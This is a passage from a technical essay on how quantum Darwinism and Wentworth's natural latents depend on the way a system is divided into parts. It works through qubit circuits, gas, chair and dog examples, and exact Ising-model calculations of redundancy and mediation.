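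The proposed solution is that observers rarely interact with objects directly. Zurek points out in *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance* that people get most of their information by sight, and that their eyes intercept only a small fraction of the photons an object emits or scatters. The remaining photons carry more copies of the same information, so other people can learn about the object without disturbing it or each other.

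A simple circuit shows how the copying works. A qubit is a quantum system with two basis states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition c₀|0⟩ + c₁|1⟩, in which case a measurement gives 0 with probability |c₀|² and 1 with probability |c₁|². A controlled-not gate acts on two qubits and flips the target if the control is 1. In Strasberg's version of the circuit, the system is one qubit, and its environment is four others that all start in |0⟩. The system qubit controls a gate on each of the four, which produces the state

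c₀|00000⟩ + c₁|11111⟩.

If the system was 0, all four environment qubits are 0, and if it was 1, they are all 1.

Quantum mutual information has the same formula as classical mutual information, with quantum (von Neumann) entropy in place of classical entropy. The five qubits are in a definite joint state, so their joint entropy is zero, but any smaller group has an entropy of 1 bit when the two outcomes are equally likely. One environment qubit therefore shares 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit with the system, as do any two or three of them. All four together share 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. The extra bit is a purely quantum correlation that an observer could access only by measuring all five qubits jointly.

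A fragment is a portion of the environment, such as one or more of these qubits. Redundancy is one over the fraction of the environment that an observer needs to learn the system's state. In the circuit, one qubit in four is enough, so the redundancy is 4. In *Relative States and the Environment*, Zurek (2007) analyzes the same model with N target qubits and finds a redundancy of N.

The gates copy only the difference between 0 and 1. If the system starts in |0⟩ − |1⟩ instead of |0⟩ + |1⟩ (leaving out normalising factors), the final state is |00000⟩ − |11111⟩ instead of |00000⟩ + |11111⟩. An observer who lacks even one of the five qubits cannot detect the change of sign. Many observers can therefore learn the properties that the environment copies many times, but in practice nobody can learn the complementary ones. Zurek's explanation of objective facts in a quantum world depends on this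 difference. He calls the states that survive the copying "pointer states", after the pointer on a measuring instrument.

Copies in real environments are imperfect, so Zurek's general definition includes a tolerance, δ. If f_δ is the smallest fraction of the environment that typically provides all but a fraction δ of the missing information about the system, the redundancy is

R_δ = 1/f_δ.

Suppose the environment has 1,000 qubits, and each ends in one of two states depending on whether the system was 0 or 1. Let the overlap between these states be 0.8, where 0 would mean perfectly distinguishable and 1 identical. The overlap for a fragment of n qubits is then 0.8ⁿ. For a small fragment and a system equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mutual information is

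I = h((1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2),

where h is the entropy of a coin with that probability of heads. One qubit shares 0.47 bits with the system and five share 0.92. With a tolerance of 10%, five qubits are enough and the redundancy is 200. With a tolerance of 1%, an observer needs ten qubits and the redundancy is 100.

An observer who measures only the fragment cannot get all of this mutual information. If one counts only the information that the best possible measurement on the fragment would provide, a 10% tolerance requires seven qubits, which gives a redundancy of about 140.

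### Where the fragments come from

Zurek acknowledges that all of this requires a division into parts. In the earlier of the two works, he writes that his considerations "depend on the ability to split the Universe as a whole into subsystems". He also assumes there that the environment consists of separate pieces which observers can access one at a time, as they can photons. His 2007 article lists "The Universe consists of systems" as its first axiom. Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, keeps a more mathematical version as a basic postulate, under which the state of a composite system belongs to a tensor product of its subsystems' state spaces.

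A tensor product structure is the quantum counterpart of a partition, and a single state space has many of them. We can find out what depends on this choice by redividing the environment in the circuit and leaving the state alone. Let the first environment qubit stay as it is, and replace each of the other three with a qubit that records whether it differs from the first. In the new description, the final state is

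c₀|0⟩|0000⟩ + c₁|1⟩|1000⟩.

Only the first environment qubit now contains any information about the system. An observer who has the other three learns nothing about it, so the redundancy has fallen from 4 to 1. No gate has acted, and the new description expresses the same physical state in terms of different qubits.

The information can also be spread out so that no small fragment contains any of it. One choice of new environment qubits turns |0000⟩ into |0000⟩ + |1111⟩ and |1111⟩ into |0000⟩ − |1111⟩. Any three of the new qubits are then in the same state whether the system was 0 or 1. The redundancy is again 1, this time because an observer needs all four.

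Redividing the environment can increase redundancy as well. Zurek compares the states that copying produces with states picked at random. In a random state, a fragment smaller than half the environment contains almost nothing about the system, while a fragment larger than half contains nearly everything, so there is no redundancy. But a standard theorem, the Schmidt decomposition, states that any definite joint state of a qubit and its environment has the form

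√p₀ |s₀⟩|ε₀⟩ + √p₁ |s₁⟩|ε₁⟩,

where s₀ and s₁ are distinguishable states of the qubit, and ε₀ and ε₁ are distinguishable states of the environment. If the environment consists of N qubits, there is always another way of dividing it into N qubits that makes ε₀ the state in which they are all 0 and ε₁ the state in which they are all 1. Under that division, the random state has a redundancy of N.

If every division of the environment is equally good, we can learn nothing from redundancy about a state except that the system and the environment are entangled. Similarly, for classical continuous variables, the Rosenblatt transformation can remove any amount of redundancy and its inverse can create it. Even the amount of entanglement depends on where we have already drawn the boundary between the system and the environment.

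Zurek's work contains several replies, although he did not write them as answers to this objection. One is that the exact count matters little when it is large. He compares it to the exact number of atoms in a large system, which hardly affects the system's thermodynamic properties. He makes this point about different formulas for mutual information, and it applies well to the thousand-qubit example, where three reasonable rules gave 100, 140 and 200. It also covers modest merging. If an object has left a hundred million records in the light around it, sorting the photons into groups of ten still leaves ten million. But recombining the environment's qubits can reduce a redundancy of any size to 1.

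He also argues that the measurement problem does not arise without subsystems. Under the Schrödinger equation, a universe without parts evolves deterministically, and asking about the outcome of a measurement requires at least a measured system and a measuring device. Anyone who raises the question that quantum Darwinism answers has therefore already accepted some division. This is a good reason to include subsystems among the postulates, but it does not determine which subsystems to use. A physicist who asks why a pointer shows one result needs a pointer and a system, but can still choose freely how to divide the rest of the universe.

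A more specific reply is based on what observers can access. An observer who catches one photon learns something about that photon, but would need two photons to learn whether they differ. The variables that destroyed the redundancy in the circuit are therefore not available in single pieces. Zurek adds that copying continues beyond the immediate environment. If distant parts of the environment interact only locally with nearer parts, the only information about the system that can pass outwards is about its pointer states. Both considerations favour photons over arbitrary combinations of photons, which makes this the strongest answer to the objection. However, it assumes that interactions and observers are local, which does not follow from the state and the rules for combining systems alone.

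### Whether the fragments hold copies of one thing

Even when the fragments are fixed, observers have to establish that their contents are copies of the same thing. Fields (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy*, argues that they cannot do this without an assumption from outside quantum theory. He accepts the mathematics of quantum Darwinism but questions what it explains.

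Suppose two observers have access to separate fragments of the environment, each containing a measuring instrument, and both instruments read 5. The match doesn't establish that a single system left a record in each fragment, because two unconnected systems could produce the same reading. In one of Fields's examples, an unseen technician is calibrating the second instrument and has picked 5 as the test value. He also mentions the disputes over the pentaquark, an exotic particle, as a case from physics in which apparent confirmation can turn out to be spurious.

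To check whether both instruments measure the same thing, the observers could trace the wires from each instrument back to its source. As they do this, they treat more and more of the environment as part of their apparatus. Fields argues that the process ends at a quantum limit, beyond which any further step disturbs the system irreversibly. At that scale, the system is entangled with the parts of the apparatus that touch it, and only a convention of notation separates the two. The observers cannot determine whether both instruments connect to the same quantum variables without destroying the entangled state, and the redundancy with it. They can only assume that the readings are copies, based on ordinary experience with stable objects, such as a tree that remains the same tree when one walks around it.

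Fields concludes that quantum Darwinism is circular as an explanation of the classical world, because it uses redundancy to explain why stable, shared objects appear but needs an assumption about such objects to establish the redundancy. He also claims, more broadly, that quantum mechanics does not determine how to divide the world into systems and environments.

His argument about the wires depends on a demanding standard of proof. If the instruments can show ten equally likely values and the observers compare them twenty times, preparing the system afresh each time, two unrelated systems would agree every time with a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. A technician could manipulate the second instrument to match the first, but then the two readings would have a common source. Contact with the system also may not always destroy redundancy. In the five-qubit circuit, someone can measure directly whether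 the system qubit is 0 or 1, and the result will agree with all four copies and leave them intact.

Fields could accept most of this. He allows that practical and theoretical considerations may provide excellent evidence that two records share a source, but he objects that gathering this evidence relies on the classical world that the theory is supposed to derive. To compare twenty trials, the observers need lasting notes and must be able to recognise the same instrument each time. This does little harm if a physicist only wants to count copies in a laboratory, but it is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that redundancy will identify the world's objects from scratch, because the observers must already treat the source as one object before they can count its copies.

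Classical statistics has a version of the same problem. When two thermometers always agree, the modeller needs to know how the records came about.

### Records that outlast the system

Strasberg's 2026 work removes one part of the division from the definition. Zurek's definition requires a fragment to share information with the system as it is now, but Strasberg observes that people use records to learn about the past. Dinosaur bones are evidence that dinosaurs existed, and the cosmic microwave background is a record of the universe about 13.5 billion years ago, when it looked nothing like it does today.

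Strasberg illustrates the difference by adding a step to the five-qubit circuit. After the system qubit is copied four times, another gate resets it to a fixed state. The qubit now shares no information with any fragment, so there is no redundancy by Zurek's measure. But each of the four copies still shows what the qubit was before the reset. Strasberg therefore measures the classical mutual information between a past event and the present results of measurements on a fragment. He calls the records redundant if fragments much smaller than the environment reveal nearly all the information about the event.

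One of Strasberg's examples is based on an experiment from Serge Haroche's laboratory, in which atoms pass through a microwave cavity and pick up information about how many photons are inside. He simulates 4,000 atoms crossing one at a time over five times the cavity's typical lifetime, so that almost no photons remain at the end. He follows several fragments of eight atoms each. Each fragment's information about the cavity's present state disappears as the photons leak away, but its information about the cavity's initial state stays constant once the fragment's last atom has passed through. The division into parts is unusually clear in this experiment because the atoms arrive separately.

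This definition doesn't require a system that persists through time. An event can be any property that the whole had at an earlier moment, and the thing that had it may no longer exist. Strasberg notes that a draft by the physicist C. Jess Riedel and Riedel's 2017 work on spatial redundancy in many-body wave functions also bear on the idea that redundancy does not require a fixed system. However, the definition still needs fragments. Strasberg takes the environment's tensor product structure as naturally given, "e.g., by locality considerations", and leaves its origin to physicists who try to derive subsystems from the dynamics. Defining redundancy over regions of space, as the title of Riedel's paper suggests, would make the choice of fragments explicit but would still divide the whole into parts.

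Having many matching fragments is also not enough for redundancy. Strasberg constructs a state in which each of N environment qubits gives the correct value of a past event with probability 1 − λ, and all N qubits always agree with each other. If λ is 0.01 and the event has two equally likely outcomes, one qubit provides 0.92 bits of information about the event, and all N together provide no more, because they are either all right or all wrong. Someone who counted the qubits that provide at least 90% of the information would find N copies, but Strasberg counts no redundancy, since an observer who checks a second qubit learns nothing new.

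Requiring the records to be independent of one another once the event is known would avoid the problem. This is the mediation condition in another setting. Strasberg shows that it is stricter than necessary, because records may depend on each other as long as larger fragments distinguish the possible events more and more reliably. The number of useful fragments therefore depends on how the records relate to each other and on how well each one matches the event.

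Strasberg holds that redundancy is necessary for objectivity but not sufficient, mainly because people may be unable to read the records. The best-known calculations of redundancy in scattered photons apply to objects much smaller than the wavelength of light (about 500 nanometres for visible light), in superpositions of positions that are also very close together. The redundant information is in the photons' phases, and human eyes cannot detect such tiny phase differences. For objects much larger than a wavelength, ordinary optics applies, and people can easily see the objects' positions from the scattered light.

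His general definition also allows different past events to have different sets of fragments, and the environment may contain several sub-environments that each divide in their own way. He requires only that the fragments come from a natural division into pieces that are "deemed accessible". A person with a phase-sensitive detector and a person relying on eyesight have access to different information in the same light, so they could count different numbers of records of the same event.

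## The view that local interaction supplies the parts

Wentworth accepts that his definitions need a list of variables, but he thinks the physical world supplies one. When Jenner and other critics published their objection in March 2023, Wentworth replied that the local structure of cause and effect gives people a strongly preferred way to divide the universe into parts. He expected this structure to be enough for different minds to converge on the same abstractions.

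Wentworth's reply starts from the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A thing can therefore directly affect only what is close to it in space and time, and can affect anything further away only through what lies between. In the AXRP interview, he describes the world as a causal graph, a network of variables with links from causes to effects, and says that in our universe the network follows the structure of spacetime.

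An ear responds to the air that touches it, and a single light-sensitive cell in an eye responds to light from one small part of the scene. An agent that evolved to use such senses therefore begins with variables that each describe one local patch. Wentworth argues that its senses do not, by default, provide variables that mix distant patches. His example is a "rotation" of five patches that are far apart, in which each new variable mixes the states of all five.

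Agents can still describe each patch differently, for instance in polar rather than Cartesian coordinates. Wentworth holds that this freedom doesn't matter for natural abstraction, because it doesn't change the information that patches share.

### Relabelling inside a patch

This last step has a short proof. Let X and Y be two parts, and relabel each with an invertible function, so that X′ = f(X) and Y′ = g(Y). If the variables are discrete, each pair of new labels corresponds to exactly one pair of old values and has the same probability. The mutual information is

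I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))],

and relabelling only changes the order of the terms in the sum. Therefore I(X′;Y′) = I(X;Y).

Relabelling continuous variables with smooth functions rescales their densities. The density of X′ at f(x) is p(x)/|f′(x)|, the density of Y′ at g(y) is p(y)/|g′(y)|, and the joint density is p(x,y)/(|f′(x)| |g′(y)|). The derivatives cancel inside the logarithm, so the mutual information again stays the same. When a part contains several variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the derivative.

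The result also covers groups of parts, since relabelling each part separately is one way of relabelling the group. A natural latent is still a natural latent after relabelling, because knowing f(X) is the same as knowing X, so H(Λ|f(X)) = H(Λ|X), and parts that are independent given the latent remain so under new labels. Resampling is also unaffected, because redrawing a part and then relabelling it gives the same distribution as relabelling it first and then redrawing it.

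Relabelling the bits in each patch of the toy gear can greatly change what the individual bits reveal without losing information. Each patch carries the direction of rotation and a private coin flip. If an engineer replaces the direction in every patch with a bit that shows whether the direction matches the coin flip (counting clockwise as heads), neither bit in a patch reveals the direction alone. The two together still do, so any two patches still share 1 bit.

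The patches have to stay whole, however. If the engineer splits each patch into its two bits, half of the parts reveal the direction under the original labels, but none do under the new ones. The proof that the choice of labels doesn't matter therefore applies only after the modeller has settled how small the parts are.

Relabelling can also make information much harder to use. The critics give the example of a one-way permutation, an invertible function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who knows its output has all the information about the input but cannot in practice recover it. Wentworth agreed that his results so far did not cover how minds represent their abstractions.

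Quantum physicists have made a similar choice. Riedel, for example, tries to separate a wavefunction into branches, which behave like distinct classical outcomes, by finding variables with redundant records in many regions of space. He wants the result to stay the same under any operation within a single region but not under operations that mix regions. He considers spatial locality one of the most fundamental constraints in physics.

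### Resampling several variables together

Wentworth's original procedure redraws one variable at a time, which gives odd results when two variables are tightly coupled to each other and independent of everything else. Each variable restores the other, as with the duplicated gear patch, so information private to the pair counts as redundant. The critics describe an extreme case in which a list contains each of its variables exactly twice. The procedure then conserves all the information in the system, although none of it is shared beyond a pair.

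A modeller can create such a pair by redescribing two neighbours. Suppose one variable is a coin flip independent of all other variables, and the variable next to it is always 0. If the modeller replaces the second variable with the sum of the two, both variables equal the coin flip. This change is local and invertible, but resampling the variables one at a time conserves 0 bits of information before it and 1 bit after it. This counts against an argument that local changes of description don't matter.

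Wentworth therefore proposed letting the procedure redraw small sets of variables together, from their joint distribution given everything else. When it redraws both copies of the coin flip together, no copy remains to determine the new values, so the amended rule conserves 0 bits under either description. It still conserves the gear's direction because the patches outside the set also contain that information.

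In a finite system, a rule that can redraw any s variables together conserves an exactly copied bit in the long run only if the bit has more than s copies. The choice of s therefore sets how widely information must spread before it counts. The critics say that a theory would need a principled way to choose s.

The amendment should also make the count insensitive to recombinations of a few neighbouring variables. Jenner tried to state this as a rule: if the procedure redraws n variables at a time, a transformation of fewer than n variables doesn't affect the redundant information. He then doubted that the rule was true for finite systems, and a small example shows that it isn't. If four variables each hold the same fair bit and the procedure redraws any three together, the fourth always restores the bit, so the procedure conserves it. Replacing the fourth variable with a record of whether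 it matches the third is a transformation of only two variables. But the record is always "yes", so nothing restores the bit when the procedure redraws the other three.

A weaker version of the rule holds. Suppose the modeller sorts the variables into non-overlapping groups of m neighbours and recombines variables only within a group. Discarding s of the new variables then affects at most s groups, which contain at most s × m of the old variables. So information that survives the loss of any s × m old variables also survives the loss of any s new ones. The same argument works with old and new variables swapped.

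For example, if a gear has 1,000 patches and the modeller recombines them in groups of ten, the direction can still be worked out after any 99 of the new variables are lost, because those variables involve at most 990 patches. Local recombination can reduce the number of copies by a factor of up to ten, but it cannot eliminate highly redundant information. In an infinitely large system, where the procedure may redraw any finite set, both descriptions conserve the same information. Jenner wanted a theory that also handles finite systems, where the size of the groups and the size of the redrawn sets both affect the answer.

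### Descriptions that mix many patches

Jenner also doubted that every reasonable change of description breaks down into local ones. He considered the centre of mass and the displacements from it a very reasonable description, although it isn't local. He suspected that Wentworth's notion of "reasonable" excluded some descriptions a physicist might want.

One possible defence is that people make local observations first and compute the centre of mass afterwards. An astronomer who wants the centre of mass of a double star begins by recording the position of each star. Wentworth's argument is about the variables an agent starts from, so it is compatible with the astronomer later using other variables.

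The defence works less well for small objects. Someone looking at a grain of sand can see roughly where the grain is, but cannot see its atoms and would have to infer their positions. Whether a centre of mass counts as local depends on patch size. If the whole grain fits inside one patch, switching to its centre of mass is a relabelling inside that patch, which is harmless according to the proof. If each atom is a patch, the same switch mixes all the patches.

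Grouping the hundred correlated particles into ten patches of ten neighbouring particles reduces the total correlation from 161 bits to 27.6. Describing each patch by its own centre of mass and nine displacements does not change this figure. Only a description that combines particles from different patches, such as Jacobi coordinates for the whole object, can reduce it to zero.

Jenner also saw no way to stop local transformations of overlapping neighbourhoods from adding up to a global one. For example, an engineer could start at the right-hand end of a row of 1,000 gear patches and replace the direction in each patch with a record of whether it matches the patch to its left. Each step involves only two adjacent patches, and an instrument that compares neighbours is as local as one that reads a single patch. But after 999 steps, only the leftmost patch still reveals the direction.

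The counting argument fails here because each new variable depends on two old ones, but recovering the direction in the 500th patch takes all of the first 500 new variables. A stricter locality requirement would be that each old variable also depends on only a few nearby new ones.

Limiting the number of rounds would enforce the requirement. In one round, the engineer pairs up neighbours and recombines the variables within each pair. After ten rounds with different pairings along the row, no variable in either description depends on more than 20 in the other. By the same counting as before, the direction then survives the loss of any 49 new variables. Jenner's objection is therefore decisive only if the number of overlapping steps can grow with the size of the system. A defender of locality could rule this out, but would need a reason for setting the limit at ten rounds rather than a hundred,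 and Wentworth's reply doesn't include one.

### What Wentworth conceded and what he left open

Wentworth's next message in the exchange addressed the broader question of finite systems but not the centre of mass or the overlapping transformations. He wrote that Jenner's instincts might be better than his own, and that the finite case was harder than he had expected. In a discussion of *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, he also said that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations.

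Wentworth's later work with Lorell made progress on approximation. They present natural latents as a framework that handles it well, and describe this as a major missing piece. The framework answers part of Jenner's complaint, because a modeller can now state how far a latent falls short of each condition in a finite system. But the theory still takes the variables as given, as does their 2025 theorem.

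The resampling rule also changed. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a procedure that redraws every variable once, all at the same time, with each new value depending on the original values of the others. Unlike the amended rule, this one preserves coupled pairs, because each copy of a coin flip is redrawn using the original value of the other copy. If a list contains fifty independent coin flips and an exact copy of each, the newer rule keeps all 50 bits, while the amended rule would eventually lose them all.

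The newer rule is meant to find a latent that mediates between all the variables on the list, so the latent can't leave out a coupled pair. A modeller who splits one physical quantity into two entries therefore changes what the latent has to contain.

### Chunk size, edges and time slices

Locality could determine which variables are neighbours. Given small patches of space at successive moments, the laws of physics constrain which patches can directly affect which others, and this rules out a list that scrambles five distant places. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth represents these relations as a graph that links adjacent chunks of metal in a gear, but the graph takes the division into chunks as given. He sketches a proof that the links stay local after accounting for everything resampling conserves, so people who know the gear's rotation can study the vibrations of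 one chunk without tracking the entire gear.

The argument from local interaction doesn't determine how large the parts should be. Wentworth told AXRP that his theorem about information at a distance doesn't refer to distance, only to what happens in the limit of many nested boundaries, which can be packed closely or loosely. In a set of slides on the natural abstraction hypothesis, he writes that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional", so the modeller chooses the chunks. Grouping the hundred particles into two halves instead of ten patches reduces their total correlation from 27.6 bits to 3.9, though both divisions respect locality. Chunks can also be too small to show which concept applies. A commenter on an essay by Wentworth and Lorell observed that a tiny cube of an animal's body usually won't reveal whether the animal is a dog or a cat, unless it happens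 to contain some DNA.

Even when the number of chunks is fixed, the information they share depends on where the edges between them fall. A row of eight patches might have four on one gear and four on another that turns independently. If a modeller divides the row where the gears meet, the two chunks share no information. If the edge lies one patch further along, the first chunk includes a piece of the second gear, and the chunks share 1 bit, the second gear's direction. Both divisions consist of connected regions, so to prefer the first, the modeller must already know where one gear ends and the other begins.

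Leon Lang, another critic, raised a related problem about Wentworth's pencils. A variable that represents a whole pencil is already a high-level object, and Lang asked where such variables come from. Physical adjacency relates the patches of wood and graphite to one another, but it doesn't pick out which collections of patches are pencils.

The length of a time slice is also a choice, and it affects even which patches are neighbours. Vibrations travel through steel at about 5 kilometres per second. If an engineer takes a snapshot of a ten-centimetre gear every microsecond, a vibration moves about 5 millimetres between snapshots, so each patch affects only the patches close to it. If the snapshots are a millisecond apart, a vibration has time to cross the gear fifty times, so every patch can influence every other between snapshots, and the graph of neighbours links them all.

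## The view that a good summary survives most choices of parts

Locality doesn't determine the size, edges or timing of the parts, but Wentworth and Lorell think these choices often matter little. In their examples, many ways of dividing a system give approximately the same natural latent. If that is true in general, two observers can divide a system differently and still find approximately the same latent, as long as both divisions are reasonable.

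Given the latent, most parts of a system are nearly independent of most others, but close neighbours usually interact in ways that the latent doesn't capture. Wentworth and Lorell therefore limit the claim to parts that avoid these local interactions, typically by leaving a gap between the parts. The chosen parts then cover only some of the system, unlike a partition, which covers all of it.

### Gases, chairs and dogs

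Suppose a cylinder contains gas under a movable piston, and the surroundings can heat the gas, compress it or let some of it escape. Let the parts be well-separated regions of the gas at one moment, near equilibrium. An engineer who measures any one region learns the temperature, pressure and density of the others. Given those quantities, Wentworth and Lorell expect the details of different regions to be nearly independent, because the molecules' motion is chaotic. Temperature, pressure and density together are therefore a natural latent over the regions. Any two of them are enough, since the ideal gas law,

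P = nkT,

gives the third. Here P is the pressure, n the number of molecules per unit volume, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant.

If the parts are instead well-separated moments of a gas in a sealed, insulated container, the natural latent is the gas's energy, which collisions don't change. Dividing this gas by region or by moment gives nearly the same summary, because the energy determines the temperature. The two divisions give different summaries for the gas in the cylinder. If somebody heats that gas between noon and one o'clock, the regions at noon share one temperature and the regions at one o'clock share another.

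The summary can also change when the parts keep the same size and spacing but come from different places. Suppose the piston pushes against a second cylinder of gas, and the two gases have the same pressure but temperatures of 300 and 600 kelvin. Two regions in the same cylinder share both temperature and pressure, while two regions in different cylinders share only pressure. If the cylinders instead exchange heat but have separate pistons, regions in different cylinders share only temperature.

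A wooden chair has two natural latents. If the parts are pieces of the chair at one moment, the latent is the chair's position and orientation, because anyone who knows the chair's shape can work these out from a single piece. If the parts are moments far enough apart that somebody could have moved the chair, the latent is the shape. Wentworth and Lorell regard the chair as a single rigid object because it has both. They leave out heat and small vibrations, which a more detailed model would have to include.

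Even for a chair, pieces of different sizes reveal the same summary with different precision. Suppose someone can locate points on a piece to within a tenth of a millimetre. From a piece one centimetre long, they can determine the chair's angle to about a hundredth of a radian, an error of a centimetre at the far end of a one-metre chair. A piece ten centimetres long reduces that error to a millimetre.

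For dogs, Wentworth and Lorell use large, non-overlapping groups of randomly chosen animals as the parts, with perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 in each. The latent is then the general statistical properties of dogs. Individual dogs would be the obvious parts but are too small, because a particular dog may have three legs although dogs usually have four.

If one dog in a hundred has three legs, the proportion in a random group of 1,000 dogs will typically be 1%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. In a random group of 10,000, it will typically be 1%, give or take 0.1. Which dogs end up in which group hardly matters as long as the choice is random. Sorting them by breed would give one group of dachshunds and another of Great Danes, and neither group's average height would be typical of dogs. Even in random groups, close relatives resemble each other in ways that the general properties of dogs don't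 explain, but most pairs of dogs are not closely related.

The dogs in a random group are scattered across the world. A group from one neighbourhood would be a worse choice, because it would over-represent the breeds popular there. The argument from local interaction therefore can't explain why random groups are good parts. Random sampling makes them good parts, as a physical gap does for parts of the gas.

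The summary also contains more when the groups are larger. Suppose one dog in a thousand belongs to a rare breed. A random group of 1,000 dogs contains none of them 37% of the time, whereas a group of 10,000 almost always contains some, so almost any group of that size shows that the breed exists. Both sizes provide the same information about legs and height, but the latent over larger groups contains more about rare kinds of dog.

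### A magnet with exact numbers

The Ising model, a simplified magnet, allows a more precise test because physicists have solved it exactly in two dimensions. It is a square grid with a tiny magnet, called a spin, at each point. Each spin points up or down. A pair of neighbouring spins has an energy of −J if they match and +J if they don't, where J > 0 is the strength of their coupling. An arrangement with total energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

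At high temperatures, distant spins are independent. At low temperatures, most spins lock into one overall direction, which is equally likely to be up or down. The change happens where sinh(2J/kT) = 1, at a temperature of about 2.269 in units of J/k. Deift, Its and Krasovsky (2012), in *Toeplitz matrices and Toeplitz determinants under the impetus of the Ising model*, recount that the physicist Lars Onsager astounded an audience in 1948 by announcing an exact formula for the magnetisation below this temperature. He and his collaborator Bruria Kaufman never published their proof. For equal couplings in both directions, the formula is

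M = [1 − 1/sinh⁴(2J/kT)]^(1/8).

Here M is the average of the spins, counting a spin as +1 if it matches the overall direction and −1 if it opposes it. At a temperature of 2.0, sinh(1) = 1.175 and M is about 0.911. A single spin therefore matches the overall direction with probability (1 + 0.911)/2, or about 96%.

Someone who looks at nine spins far apart from one another can take a majority vote. Given the overall direction, the nine are nearly independent, and each is wrong with probability q = 0.0443. The majority is wrong with probability

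Σ C(9,j) qʲ (1−q)⁹⁻ʲ, summed over j = 5,…,9,

which is about 0.000019, or twice in 100,000. In bits, one spin leaves 0.26 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the direction, and nine distant spins leave about 0.0001.

This calculation doesn't depend on which nine spins the observer picks, as long as they are far apart. Two people who look at entirely different sets of nine will reach the same conclusion more than 99.99% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell have this kind of stability in mind.

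Above the critical temperature, distant chunks of the grid share no information, so the natural latent over them is a constant. The same chunks therefore have different natural latents at different temperatures. Wentworth and Lorell treat a change in which quantities are natural latents, and not just in their values, as the defining feature of a phase change. They also give the example of a gas freezing into a rigid solid. Any piece of the solid reveals the position and orientation of the whole, which no region of the gas does.

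### Neighbours and gaps

The overall direction doesn't account for everything that nearby spins share. If a spin opposes the overall direction, its neighbours are much more likely to oppose it too. The exact solution gives the following figures at a temperature of 2.0:

| Position of the second spin | Distance in grid spacings | Chance that it opposes the overall direction, given that the first spin does |
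|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 1 | 28% |
| One diagonal step away | 1.4 | 17% |
| Two diagonal steps away | 2.8 | 7.5% |
| Three diagonal steps away | 4.2 | 5.4% |
| Very far away | – | 4.4% |

This clumping makes a compact block less informative than the same number of scattered spins. At this temperature, each mismatched pair of neighbours reduces an arrangement's probability by a factor of e. A clump of five or six reversed spins can have a boundary that crosses only ten pairs, and such a clump can be placed in twenty ways that make it the majority of a three-by-three block. These twenty clumps alone make the block's majority wrong at least 45 times in 100,000, compared with 2 times in 100,000 for nine distant spins.

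Mediation degrades more than redundancy. Two adjacent spins share about 0.0225 bits even given the overall direction. This is small, but large parts can have many adjacent pairs between them. Counting only adjacent pairs that are at least ten spacings from one another gives a lower bound on the total, since these pairs are almost independent.

For each of three ways to choose two parts of a grid with 1,000 spins on each side, either part is enough to infer the overall direction almost perfectly.

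| The two parts | Dependence that remains once one knows the direction |
|---|---|
| Alternate spins, like the black and white squares of a chessboard | At least 200 bits |
| The left and right halves | At least 2 bits |
| The two halves, leaving out a strip 40 columns wide between them | Far less than a millionth of a bit |

The direction is a good natural latent only in the last case. In the other two, the parts share more through their common boundary than through the direction, which is only 1 bit. Enlarging the halves makes the direction a worse natural latent because it lengthens the boundary, even though each half then predicts the direction more reliably.

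A narrow gap solves the problem, because correlations shrink exponentially with distance. At a temperature of 2.0, they fall by at least a factor of ten for every additional five spacings, so a chunk with ten times the boundary needs a gap only about five spacings wider.

A modeller can also deal with the leftover dependence instead of avoiding it. *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* sketches a proof that, once one knows the overall direction, the remaining dependence still passes only between adjacent spins. The proof starts from the total of all the spins, whose distribution at low temperatures has two narrow peaks, one for each direction. For 10,000 spins at a temperature of 2.0, the peaks are at about +9,100 and −9,100, each with a standard deviation of about 90.

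Suppose we multiply the probability of every arrangement by e^(total/1,000), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Within a peak, this changes the relative probabilities by only about 9% per standard deviation. But it raises the probability of the positive peak relative to the negative one by a factor of about 80 million. The resulting distribution is almost the same as the one we would have after learning that the direction is up. Because the total is a sum over individual spins, though, the new factor adds no links between them. It is physically equivalent to a weak external magnetic field.

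This lets an observer study one chunk using the overall direction and the spins near it, without modelling the rest of the grid. The method works only if the peaks are much farther apart than they are wide. *Conditional On Long-Range Signal* notes that many systems, but not all, meet this requirement, and leaves open what structure could replace it in the others.

### How far apart and how large

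Phrases such as "sufficiently far apart" and "large enough" need a standard. For distance, physicists have one in the correlation length, ξ, the distance over which the correlation between two spins falls by a factor of e. Below the critical temperature, as *Correlation Function in Ising Models* explains, one has to subtract the effect of the magnetisation first, because otherwise the shared direction would keep the correlation high at any distance. For spins along a row, the exact solution gives

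1/ξ = 2[2J/kT + ln tanh(J/kT)].

| Temperature | Chance that one spin shows the direction | Correlation length in grid spacings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 96% | 2.2 |
| 2.2 | 89% | 9.1 |
| 2.26 | 81% | 70 |

A gap of ten correlation lengths would be about 22 spacings at a temperature of 2.0 and 700 at 2.26, so the strip of 40 columns is ample at the lower temperature and much too narrow at the higher one. *Universal role of correlation entropy in critical phenomena* applies the same standard to information. It calculates the mutual information between two spins at various temperatures and distances, and reports that the entropies of separate pieces add up only beyond a finite correlation length.

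At the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite. The correlation between two spins falls only as the distance to the power of −1/4, according to *Freezing transition of the directed polymer in a 1+d random medium*, so it halves when the distance grows sixteenfold. *Fifty Years of the Exact Solution of the Two-Dimensional Ising Model* describes the system at this temperature as scale invariant, meaning that it looks statistically the same at every magnification.

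Larger chunks therefore don't help. For two square chunks of width L separated by a much larger distance R, the correlation between their average spins falls roughly as (L/R)^(1/4). The chunks would have to be about 10,000 times their width apart to reduce it to about a tenth. At shorter distances, the chunks are correlated but don't reliably point the same way, so neither a constant nor the direction is a good latent.

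How large the parts should be depends on how precise the summary has to be. Suppose an observer can measure the velocity of every molecule in a cubic cell of air at 300 kelvin and normal pressure. With N molecules, the relative error is √(2/(3N)) for the temperature estimate and 1/√N for the density estimate. Suppose also that the air in the room is slightly out of equilibrium, with its temperature rising by 1 kelvin per metre of height.

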